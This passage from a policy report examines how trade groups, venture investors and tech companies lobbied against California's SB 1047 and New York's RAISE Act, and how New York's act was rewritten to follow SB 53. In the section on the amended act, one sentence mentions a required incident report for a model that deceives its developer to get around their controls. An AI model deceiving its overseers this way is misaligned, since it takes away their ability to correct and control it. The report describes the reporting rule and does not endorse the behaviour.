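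The comparison between the 1998 Internet Tax Freedom Act and a moratorium on state AI laws is weaker on substance. The act covered only a narrow set of taxes and left states free to punish fraud and protect consumers online. Taxes from several states on the same sale add up, whereas a developer can write one safety framework for every state that requires the same one. The act was also less restrictive than a moratorium that suspended existing AI laws, because it let states that already taxed internet access keep doing so for many years.

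Privacy law is the usual example of what happens when Congress does not act. California passed a broad consumer privacy law in 2018, other states followed with their own, and Congress never passed a general law to replace them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that businesses complain of differing consent rules and heavy compliance costs. But industry lobbyists added to the variation by helping to write the weaker alternative that many states adopted. Companies may have partly chosen the patchwork because they preferred two models to one strict model.

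Private lawsuits are another source of cost. Illinois's 2008 law on biometric data, such as scans of people's faces, lets individuals sue, and a class action under it led to a $650 million settlement with Facebook. CCIA lists private lawsuits among the ways that a single state can freeze a whole category of AI tools nationwide. That concern is reasonable, but only state attorneys general can seek penalties for breaches of the frontier laws' safety duties.

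Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that Europe "would never allow its member states" to regulate AI by themselves. The European Union set common rules by passing the AI Act, which imposes binding duties on the developers of the most powerful models. The European example therefore supports a uniform law with substantial requirements more than it supports a pause on state laws with nothing to replace them.

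### Whether Congress should act

Defenders of the state laws reply that states can test ideas before Congress adopts them. In a letter to congressional leaders, California Attorney General Rob Bonta (2025) called states "laboratories of democracy" and asked that any federal AI law be "a floor, not a ceiling". Illinois's audit rule is a good example. If qualified auditors appear and the audits reveal broken promises, Congress will have evidence for a national rule. The mistake will be limited to one state if the audits turn into expensive paperwork.

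Bonta also noted that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in California, as proof that regulation and innovation can coexist. The figure is weak evidence about SB 53 because the law had not yet taken effect. Most of those companies grew in California for other reasons, such as its universities and investors.

Defenders of state AI laws cannot fully rely on both of their arguments, because states are useful laboratories only if their laws differ, while the reply that states copy one another depends on their laws being similar. The three states' frontier laws come close to a reasonable compromise, because they share most of their text and Illinois tests one large addition. Chatbot laws vary more, so they offer more to learn from, but they cost companies more to follow.

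Critics also objected that preemption could leave nothing in place of the state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, warned in its *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) that the moratorium then before Congress would create a "regulatory vacuum" across several areas of technology policy. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, argued that federal lawmakers should not both refuse to act and stop the states from acting.

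The Brennan Center's argument overstates the law. Congress deregulated airline fares in 1978 and barred states from regulating them, and the Supreme Court has treated that as valid preemption because it gave airlines a federal right to set their own fares. Congress could probably give AI developers a similar right. The argument is much stronger as policy. Congress could expect competition between airlines to hold down fares, but competition between AI developers gives them a reason to release models sooner and does not by itself make them disclose test results showing that a model is dangerous.

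Inconsistent state rules are a reason to have one national rule, but they do not determine what it should require. Congress could end the inconsistency by adopting Illinois's law nationwide, including its audit requirement, by adopting California's weaker version, or by barring every state from regulating frontier models. Developers' obligations would be equally uniform under all three options, but the public would have very different levels of protection.

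A federal floor would be a partial remedy, because developers would still have to watch for stricter state rules. States would have less reason to go further if the floor included yearly audits and incident reports within 72 hours. The state laws also allow some federal rules to substitute for their own, so Congress could reduce duplication without overriding any state.

CCIA and NetChoice object to the audits and other duties as well as to the differences between state laws. A national law as strict as Illinois's would resolve their complaint about the patchwork but not most of their other objections.

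## Letters, testimony and veto requests: California's SB 1047

Trade associations and think tanks opposed SB 1047 from its first committee hearing in April 2024 until Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. They never came close to defeating it in a floor vote, although the sponsor removed several provisions they disliked. Newsom's main reason for the veto closely matches an argument in one of their letters. But he rejected two of their other arguments, and Google, Meta, venture capital firms and prominent Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. The veto is therefore weak evidence that the groups' letters influenced Newsom.

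### How the groups work on a bill

A group that follows bills in many states usually writes to each bill's first committee, sends a witness to the hearing, proposes amendments and, if the bill passes anyway, asks the governor to veto it. It can reuse much of its writing because bills in different states often share text and the objections to them change little.

In 2022 the news site The Markup examined lobbying in 31 states that had considered consumer privacy bills. It counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms representing large technology companies and their trade groups, and found TechNet active in at least 10 states. The count doesn't measure what the lobbyists achieved, but it shows that the industry already had people in most state capitals before AI safety bills were introduced there.

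The California Senate Judiciary Committee met on April 2, 2024, to consider SB 1047 and other bills. It allowed each side two main witnesses per bill, with two minutes each, a limit that encourages groups to work together. Anyone else could give only a name, an affiliation and a position, which the chair called "me, too" testimony, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). Four minutes per side is too short for a detailed case against a complicated bill, so opponents had to make most of their case in writing.

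### The first letters

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. He had published an outline the previous September to invite comments but received few. Chamber of Progress wrote to the Judiciary Committee on March 11, three weeks before the hearing.

The bill's first version required a developer to decide, before training a very large model, whether it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. A developer that ruled them out had to certify this under penalty of perjury. Chamber of Progress (2024) objected that nobody can know before training what a model will be able to do, and that the bill also counted capabilities that outside experts could add later by modifying the model. It called the certification "effectively impossible" and predicted that the bill would halt the development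 of such models.

Both objections to the certification were fair, but the prediction was overstated. A developer that couldn't rule out dangerous capabilities could still train the model if it adopted safeguards and no unreasonable risk remained.

Chamber of Progress also dismissed the dangers as nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality". Senate Judiciary Committee staff quoted the phrase in their analysis and replied that it contradicted public statements by industry leaders and leading AI researchers. They took the complaint about workability more seriously and suggested that Wiener define his terms more clearly. But they also suggested stronger oversight, perhaps through outside audits, an idea that came partly from the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill.

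The analysis listed about 40 supporters and nine opponents. The opponents included CCIA, TechNet, SIIA and the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which led a coalition of business groups against the bill. After the committee approved the bill, CalChamber (2024) argued that the federal government was already dealing with the subject. The coalition cited President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required some developers to share safety test results with federal officials. Wiener warned that summer that the Republican Party had promised to repeal the order, The Markup reported in *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

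### The Assembly hearing

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the Assembly's privacy committee heard it on June 18. Wiener had made large changes by then. The first version also covered models that matched the performance of very large ones, so a cheap, efficient model might eventually have been covered. The June version covered a newly trained model only if the computing power cost more than $100 million. This change addressed much of the objection about startups, but opponents still chose a small company as their first witness.

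The witness, from a San Diego weather forecasting business, admitted that the bill would not cover the company's model. The witness argued instead that small firms would suffer if other people misused a larger model those firms had built on and the state shut it down in response. This was more reasonable than claiming that the bill regulated small firms directly, but the attorney general could seek a shutdown only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety.

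CalChamber's Ronak Daylami, the second witness, told the committee that the amendments were the most substantial so far but did "very little" to ease the coalition's main concerns. Daylami also warned that companies might choose to build AI in a neighboring state. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to developers doing business in California, wherever they did their work. He later told startup founders that people had also predicted an exodus over California's 2018 privacy law, but that none had happened.

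Most of the groups testified in a single sentence, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Lobbyists for TechNet, CCIA, Chamber of Progress and others gave their names and registered their opposition. One lobbyist spoke for both CTA and the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance in the same sentence. BSA opposed the bill "unless amended", which signaled that it might drop its opposition if Wiener made the right changes. Such testimony adds to the list of opponents without giving legislators a new reason to vote against the bill.

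Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and takes no position on legislation, estimated that the safety tests would take a few weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and several million. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is less than a tenth of the training cost. The estimate weakens CalChamber's warnings about high compliance costs, though it does not include legal fees or the risk of lawsuits.

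Wiener made the bill sound milder than it was. He told the committee that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe had happened and the developer had not done its safety evaluation. The bill also allowed action over an imminent threat, and Wiener did not limit civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat until August. He called the bill's liability "dramatically narrower" than existing law. Joe Patterson, the committee's vice chair, asked whether the bill would stop other lawsuits, and Wiener said it would not. So the new liability, even if narrow, would have added to developers' legal risk.

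### The claim that developers could go to jail

Opponents made this claim in several forms, some more accurate than others. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wrote that a developer who misrepresented a model's capabilities to the state could be jailed for perjury. This was a fair description, because the bill required certification under penalty of perjury.

Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, circulated a letter signed by more than 130 founders. They wrote that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Chamber of Progress similarly argued on a campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, that developers would have to imagine every harmful use of their models, that failing to do so could lead to a perjury charge, and that perjury carries up to four years in prison.

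These versions were misleading because perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so a developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed perjury. Wiener published a letter on July 1 objecting to "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" by Y Combinator and a16z, according to Fortune (2024).

In its August 2 reply, a16z (2024) conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. It now argued that company officers would have to swear to uncertain judgments, such as how much harm a model might cause, and might fear prosecution if they left out an unlikely disaster. Lawyers would advise them to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certifications less informative. This was a better argument than the one about jail for honest mistakes, because fear of an investigation can change behavior even when a conviction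 is unlikely. Wiener removed the perjury provision two weeks later.

### The claim that the bill covered startups

The same a16z letter set out the most detailed case that SB 1047 would regulate startups. It correctly said that the June version covered anyone who fine-tuned (further trained) a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, as the bill's supporters estimated, that much fine-tuning would have cost about $30 million. Few startups could have afforded this in 2024, but the cost would fall as computing became cheaper.

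Other parts of the case were wrong or poorly supported:

- a16z called the $100 million threshold largely meaningless because many AI startups had raised more than that from investors. The threshold applied to the computing cost of training one model, not to the money a company had raised.
- It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations. Its examples were models that Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained from scratch, for which the threshold was 10^26.
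- It said anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. But the bill put the duties on developers, and it counted people who modified a model as developers only if they fine-tuned it above the computing threshold, according to the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024).

a16z also argued that the state's proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, could widen the bill's reach from 2027. The division could indeed have changed the computing thresholds. It could not have changed the $100 million minimum for newly trained models, which only the legislature could lower.

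### The August amendments

On August 15, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments that answered many of these complaints. Wiener said they addressed "core concerns from industry leaders", though not every request (Campus Technology, *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*, 2024). The table draws on a list by Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill (Calvin, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*), and on the letters opponents sent afterwards.

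| Subject of complaint | Change on August 15 | Complaint that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Perjury penalty | Removed | None |
| Frontier Model Division | Removed, with its main powers moved to an existing agency | The agency could still change which models the bill covered |
| Duty to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Lowered to "reasonable care" | Developers still had to think about misuse by others |
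| Fine-tuning by smaller companies | No duties below $10 million in computing costs, a limit that no agency could change | Startups might lose access to larger developers' models |
| Penalties where no harm occurred | Limited to harm or an imminent threat | Liability was still too great |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | No change listed | The checks invaded customers' privacy |

CalChamber's coalition acknowledged some of the amendments but still urged Assembly members to vote no. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), dated August 23, compared the bill to a law that made engine designers "automatically liable" for any dangerous car that someone else built with their engine. The comparison was inaccurate because SB 1047 required reasonable care, and the amendments made clear that a developer was responsible only if its model caused or materially enabled the harm.

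CalChamber also complained that the definition of critical harm was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns. In June, the privacy committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had said that nobody had objected to her directly about that definition. The June text covered cyberattacks only if they hit critical infrastructure and caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, so an ordinary phishing campaign would have fallen well short.

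In the same alert, CalChamber wrote that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. Amendments can still help a group that believes this by reducing the damage if the bill passes, but they won't win its support. Anthropic instead offered to support the bill if Wiener made certain changes, including dropping the Frontier Model Division. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) credited the company and others with the amendments. The trade associations had also attacked the division, so it is hard to say whose objections mattered most.

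### The requests for a veto

The groups began writing to Newsom before the legislature passed the bill. On August 22, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked him to veto it if it passed, saying it was premature and duplicated federal work. The Chamber also warned that the bill could discourage the use of open models, which small businesses rely on to compete with larger companies.

Five days later, eight organizations sent the joint letter that R Street published as *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). They were Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, R Street, TechFreedom, Engine, two regional business groups (the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group), and Context Fund, which had published its own analysis of the bill. The signatories described themselves as coming "from across the ideological spectrum". That was partly true, since Chamber of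 Progress appeals to Democrats and R Street favors limited government, but NetChoice was funding TechFreedom that year.

Chamber of Progress probably wrote much of the letter. Several sentences repeat its March letter almost word for word, including one that praises California's engineers, universities and "entrepreneurial zeal". In March, Chamber of Progress had praised CalCompute, a planned public computing service for researchers, but the August signatories complained that it had shrunk to a feasibility study.

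The signatories conceded that the bill's supporters had accepted several amendments "in good faith". They argued that the changes could not fix the bill's basic flaw, which was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. They also called the harms "entirely theoretical" and noted that nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties.

They also cited research concluding that language models cannot learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. This evidence was weaker, because a person could use a model to help build a weapon or attack a power grid even if the model never learned anything on its own.

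The signatories also objected to the $100 million threshold, which depended on the average market price of cloud computing. Because large customers negotiate their own prices, the signatories thought that an average would be nearly impossible to calculate and that developers would be subject to regulators' discretion. The June version of the bill had largely addressed this by letting each developer make its own reasonable assessment of the cost.

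The Assembly passed the bill on August 28. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 votes in favor. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day. Opponents continued to request a veto in September, including the National Venture Capital Association, which represents hundreds of investment firms and the companies they fund (NVCA, 2024).

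### Companies, investors and members of Congress

Google and Meta, which paid several of the trade associations, also wrote to legislators themselves. Google warned that the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models like its own Llama, which had been downloaded more than 300 million times. OpenAI also opposed the bill. These companies could describe the likely effect on their own products more easily than a trade association speaking for many members could.

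Some of the most politically useful opposition came from Democrats in Congress. On August 7, Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill focused on "hypothetical risks rather than demonstrable risks". In the letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats, she predicted that developers would stop releasing open models because they could be liable for other people's misuse. She also objected to the "kill switch" requirement, though Assembly staff had explained in June that developers needed to be able to shut down only the models they controlled.

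The groups used this support in their lobbying. Two days after Lofgren wrote her letter, CalChamber (2024) publicized it along with academic researchers' opposition to the bill. Its floor alert quoted Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, who had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Her objections were harder for a Democratic governor to dismiss than a trade association's. The US Chamber cited Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna, and the joint letter quoted eight members of California's congressional delegation.

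This makes the groups' influence harder to isolate. They may have persuaded some members of Congress to oppose the bill, or only quoted people who had reached the same view on their own.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom had voiced doubts before the groups asked for a veto. At an AI symposium in May, he warned that California could put itself "in a perilous position" if it regulated too much. In September, he told a technology conference that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*.

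His veto message, Newsom (2024), accepted some of the opponents' arguments and rejected others.

| Opponents' argument | Newsom's response |
|---|---|
| A model's size is a poor measure of its danger | Accepted, as his main reason for the veto |
| The law should target harmful uses | Partly accepted. He faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting |
| The harms are theoretical | Rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve", but wanted rules based on evidence |
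| The federal government should handle it | Rejected. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" |
| Developers would be liable for other people's misuse | Not mentioned |
| Startups and open models would suffer | Not mentioned, apart from a general concern about innovation |

Newsom's veto message most closely matches CalChamber's floor alert, which called the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow" because it equated size with risk. Newsom made both criticisms, writing that smaller models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered and that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems.

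Newsom or his aides may have taken the argument from CalChamber, but it was common enough by then for Newsom to call the choice of threshold "key to the debate". He credited California with 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, whereas Chamber of Progress and CalChamber had both written 35, which suggests that he was not simply copying their letters.

Newsom's objection, like the AI Alliance's complaint about computing thresholds, pointed toward a broader law rather than a weaker one. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". On the day of the veto, he announced that experts would help the state develop safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2024, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*). Their work informed SB 53, which Chamber of Progress also opposed.

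## Advertising, petitions and the rewriting of New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 despite the trade associations' objections. Over the next six months, opponents added advertisements, text messages and an online petition to their usual letters. Governor Kathy Hochul then had most of the act replaced with text from California's SB 53. The rewrite suited the opponents by removing the ban on releasing dangerous models and cutting the maximum fines by 90%. The change that most weakened incident reporting came with the California text, and the opponents had not asked for it in any of their published letters.

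### Letters before the vote

On May 12, 2025, eight organizations asked New York's legislative leaders in a letter to drop the bill: Chamber of Progress, SIIA, BSA, CCIA, Engine, NetChoice, R Street and TechFreedom. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute also signed in his own name, with a footnote explaining that the Institute did not endorse it. Five of the eight organizations had signed the joint request for a veto of SB 1047.

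The R Street Institute's letter, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, argued that yearly audits and testing before release would slow the industry and hurt new companies most. It also asked why, if frontier models were so dangerous, the bill exempted Empire AI, a computing project involving the state's universities. The question was fair, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a university trains it. The final law still exempts Empire AI by name.

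The signatories also warned that developers might need state approval before releasing models, and that fines would depend on how much a company spent on computing. Neither provision is in the bill's two amended drafts, 6953-A and 6953-B, so the groups may have been describing the original version.

About 30 venture capital investors followed on May 29 with a letter, which Empire Report published as *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). They mainly opposed the audits, arguing that few qualified auditors existed and that the requirement would give an unproven industry power over product development. NetChoice made much the same objection in Illinois a year later.

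On June 3, CCIA (2025) asked Assembly leaders to end the session without a vote on the bill. It objected to a clause that would void contract terms shifting liability from a developer to its users. Open-source licenses usually include such terms, because the developer cannot supervise how people use software they have downloaded.

Before the vote, the sponsors dropped the audits, the clause on contracts and the protections for whistleblowers, all of which appear in draft 6953-A in the New York State Senate's records. They also narrowed developers' responsibility for misuse. In the earlier draft, it was enough that a developer had made a harm "substantially easier or more likely". In the version that passed, the developer's conduct had to be a substantial factor, and the misuse had to be a foreseeable and probable result that the developer could reasonably have prevented.

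The opponents' letters may have prompted some of these changes. But the letters did not criticize the whistleblower protections, so they don't explain why the sponsors removed those protections.

### The veto requests

Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Senate, and Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. The Senate passed the bill on June 12, as Gounardes announced in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025). Five days later, NetChoice and CCIA both called for a veto.

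In NetChoice's *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) called standards such as "unreasonable risk" and "reasonable protections" "perilously ambiguous". Both phrases were in the bill that had just passed. In its own request, CCIA (2025) said the bill would take away the legal protections that developers use to manage their liability for other people's actions, but this appears to refer to the clause on contracts, which the sponsors had already removed.

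### The American Innovators Network

The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, took its case against the RAISE Act to voters. The network says it speaks for "Little Tech", a name that venture investors and their allies use for startups. While the bill was in the legislature, the network sent out a memo opposing it and other AI bills, and planned to spend at least six figures on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*. In the memo, it warned that teachers and domestic violence organizations could face legal trouble for using AI. The RAISE Act could not have had that effect, because its duties fell only on large developers.

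After the bill passed, the network shifted its focus to Hochul. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025. One firm promised "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and organizing online petitions.

The network also spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the act. These appeared more than 6 million times, at about one cent per showing. Its Facebook ads cost between $57,000 and almost $70,000 and appeared about 2 million times, at about three cents per showing. Some of the Facebook ads included a form letter to send to Governor Hochul. The counts do not show how many different people saw the ads or whether any of them wrote to her.

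Visitors to the network's petition page could ask Hochul for a veto and agree to receive automated text messages. In the weeks before her decision, the network texted New Yorkers warnings that the act would destroy jobs, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Gounardes mocked the messages, saying they claimed the act "will destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate".

American Innovators Network also predicted on its petition page, *Protect New York’s Tech Economy*, that "every startup will eventually be covered". The network wrote that the act's $100 million threshold counted computing costs over a company's entire life, including all its research. But the bill that the New York State Senate passed counted only the cost of each frontier model's final training run. Those costs added up across a company's frontier models, but a startup that never trained one would have had no costs to count.

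The network made a similar claim about distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one. The act treated a distilled version of a frontier model as a frontier model if it cost more than $5 million, but a company had duties only if it had spent more than $100 million on frontier models in total. A startup whose distilled models cost $6 million each could have trained 16 of them without reaching $100 million.

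The bill would have covered some companies with little revenue. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, which is thought to carry out very large training runs but does not yet sell anything. Venture investors have a strong interest in heavily funded companies like this, which have little in common with a ten-person startup. Startups and investors were also divided over the bill, with some supporting it, so the network did not speak for startups in general, though it may have spoken for its own members.

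Bores said he had given the leading AI companies an early draft a year before, and that some had commented in detail. He complained that California venture capital groups had declined to suggest changes and then spent money to kill the bill. This is Bores's account, and the network did not respond to Transformer's questions.

### The AI Alliance and its universities

The AI Alliance, which had written to legislators in June, began its own advertising campaign on November 23. In *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, an article for The Verge, Field (2025) estimated that the group spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on Meta's platforms and that the ads may have reached more than two million people. The ads warned that the act would stifle job growth and slow an industry that supported 400,000 jobs. That figure is the industry's total workforce, not an estimate of the jobs at risk.

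The alliance's members include Meta, IBM, Intel and Oracle, as well as New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon and other universities. Field asked several of the universities whether they knew about the ads. Only Northeastern replied, and it did not comment before publication, so it is unknown whether any university approved of the campaign.

The act posed little threat to the universities because it exempted academic research at accredited colleges. But their membership helped the alliance present itself to legislators as representing "academic experts" as well as companies. Chilson's footnote on the May letter made clear that his employer had taken no position, but the alliance's letter included no such disclaimer for its members.

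Meta also belonged to NetChoice and CCIA, so it was a member of at least three groups that opposed the act. In 2024, another group that Meta funded had already spent at least $150,000 on Facebook ads against AI regulation, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. In the ads, the group claimed that regulation would harm small businesses and help China overtake the United States, and it often urged people to write to their representatives.

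### Google's unseen petition

A company can also organize public opposition without putting its name on it. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* described how Google did this in 2025 against AB 566, a California bill requiring web browsers to offer a setting that tells websites not to share a user's personal information. Google emailed small business owners, warned them that the bill would make it harder to reach customers through online ads, and asked them to sign a petition against it.

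The petition officially came from the Connected Commerce Council, which Google and Amazon fund. Google had taken no public position on the bill. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, the bill's author, did not know about the emails until a reporter asked him about them.

The council's claim to represent small businesses was already in doubt. The council had once published a directory of 5,000 members, many of whom told Politico they had never joined.

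The petition itself may have achieved little. Lowenthal said his office never received the signatures, and the legislature passed the bill. By then he had delayed its start until 2027 and added liability protections for browser companies, but he attributed the changes to unnamed "colleagues and stakeholders".

Lobbying records left Google's role unclear. The company reported paying the California Chamber of Commerce almost $100,000 for lobbying and TechNet $2,500. Both groups opposed the bill, but the payments could also have covered lobbying on other bills. Google reported no lobbying payments to the Connected Commerce Council.

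The case shows that legislators cannot assume that small businesses started the petitions they sign. It concerned privacy, however, so it is not evidence that Google ran a similar campaign against the RAISE Act.

### How Hochul rewrote the act

A New York governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill, but once it formally reaches her, she has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it, veto it or agree on changes with the sponsors. This schedule gave opponents of the RAISE Act six months to lobby Hochul and her staff, compared with about one month for SB 1047 in California. Negotiations over changes are private, so outsiders cannot tell who asked for which wording.

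Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator backed the push for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, concentrated their lobbying money on bills like the RAISE Act.

In Tech Oversight Project's *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (2025), more than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign the bill as passed. The San Francisco Public Press found that 73 of the 79 letters sent to legislators backed the bill.

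People on both sides also raised money for Hochul's reelection, so the donations are poor evidence of why she chose one text over the other. In October, Bores co-hosted an event that brought in nearly $250,000. The investor Ron Conway, who had signed the May 29 letter, and Julie Samuels, president of the technology industry group Tech:NYC, helped Hochul raise money in San Francisco.

In December, Hochul sent the bill back with its text replaced by a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if the sponsors refused. The sponsors negotiated to keep some of their provisions. Fox News reported that Hochul's rewrite gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does, but the final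 agreement restored the original 72 hours.

Hochul signed the June bill on December 19 on the condition that legislators amend it. The sponsors introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026. If the amendment had failed, the stronger June version would have taken effect.

### What changed

The table compares the bill as passed with the amended act, which the New York State Senate lists as S. 8828. The last column covers only the opponents' published letters and campaign pages.

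| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 | Public objection from opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Barred if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No bar | Yes. NetChoice called the standard vague |
| Safety plan | Had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk | Must describe how the developer handles ten topics | Yes. NetChoice and the AI Alliance called the standard unclear |
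| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Partly. NetChoice complained of "massive liability" |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over $100 million in computing costs for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Yes. The American Innovators Network said startups would be covered |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | None specific |
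| Theft of a model | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if it results in death or injury | None specific |
| Records of safety tests | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries of the results | Only general complaints about paperwork |
| Size of disaster covered | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage | None specific |
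| Start date | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2027 | None specific |

Every change in the table follows California's SB 53 except the higher fine for repeat violations and the start date. The sections New York borrowed are about 95% identical to California's text, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

The new rule on theft may matter most in practice. The June version would have required a developer to tell the state within 72 hours if someone stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended act, the developer does not have to report the theft until someone dies or is injured as a result, when a warning is much less useful. A spokesperson for Gounardes said the senator had considered theft of a model a serious enough warning sign to report by itself.

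The San Francisco Public Press described this kind of reporting as "an exercise in post-disaster documentation", but one remaining requirement still provides early warning. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt.

Other changes made the act stricter. A disaster now has to be only about half as deadly as before for the act to cover it. The act also covers some companies that the June version left out, because a model no longer has to cost more than $100 million to count as a frontier model. A startup that spent $40 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations would have had no duties under the June version, but under the amended act it has the lighter duties that apply to smaller frontier developers.

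### Which changes the opponents had sought

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul wrote that the June bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Her objection closely resembles NetChoice's complaint about ambiguous standards. The rewrite removed the main standard NetChoice had attacked, the ban on creating an unreasonable risk.

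NetChoice and CCIA had asked for a veto but did not get one. The final result was closer to what AI companies and startups had pressed for. Axios reported that they wanted major changes and had suggested the act follow SB 53 more closely.

The origin of the narrower rule on theft is less obvious. California legislators had made the same change to SB 53 shortly before passing it, while technology lobbyists were objecting to early drafts. The legislators' correspondence is exempt from disclosure, so it is unclear who proposed the change. If lobbyists won it in California, they also got it in New York without having to argue for it again, because Hochul adopted the California text.

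Gounardes said he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations and that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach. He took part in the talks, so his account is better evidence of influence than the number of ads or letters. But he had a reason to blame lobbyists for a compromise he had accepted. Hochul had blocked earlier attempts to restrict AI and may have preferred a milder law anyway.

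### Reactions and the 2026 elections

Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the signing as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". In the American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, its director, Vanessa Day, thanked Hochul for recognizing the needs of Little Tech but said the act added to "a growing patchwork" for small developers. Tech:NYC's description fits the law better because the amended act closely follows SB 53.

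The fight over the act continued in the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, funded mainly by Andreessen Horowitz's founders and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, spent about $8 million against Bores when he ran for Congress, even though it supported the amended act, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Anthropic-backed groups spent millions to help him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, after the two sides had spent $21.3 million on his race, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes. Meta put $65 million into two super PACs of its own, which concentrated on state candidates. In November, the side that crypto and AI super PACs supported lost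 nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the day after the election, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). That count combines the two industries, so it does not show how AI money alone performed. The AI super PACs' largest general election bet failed in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

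## Model legislation and the right to compute

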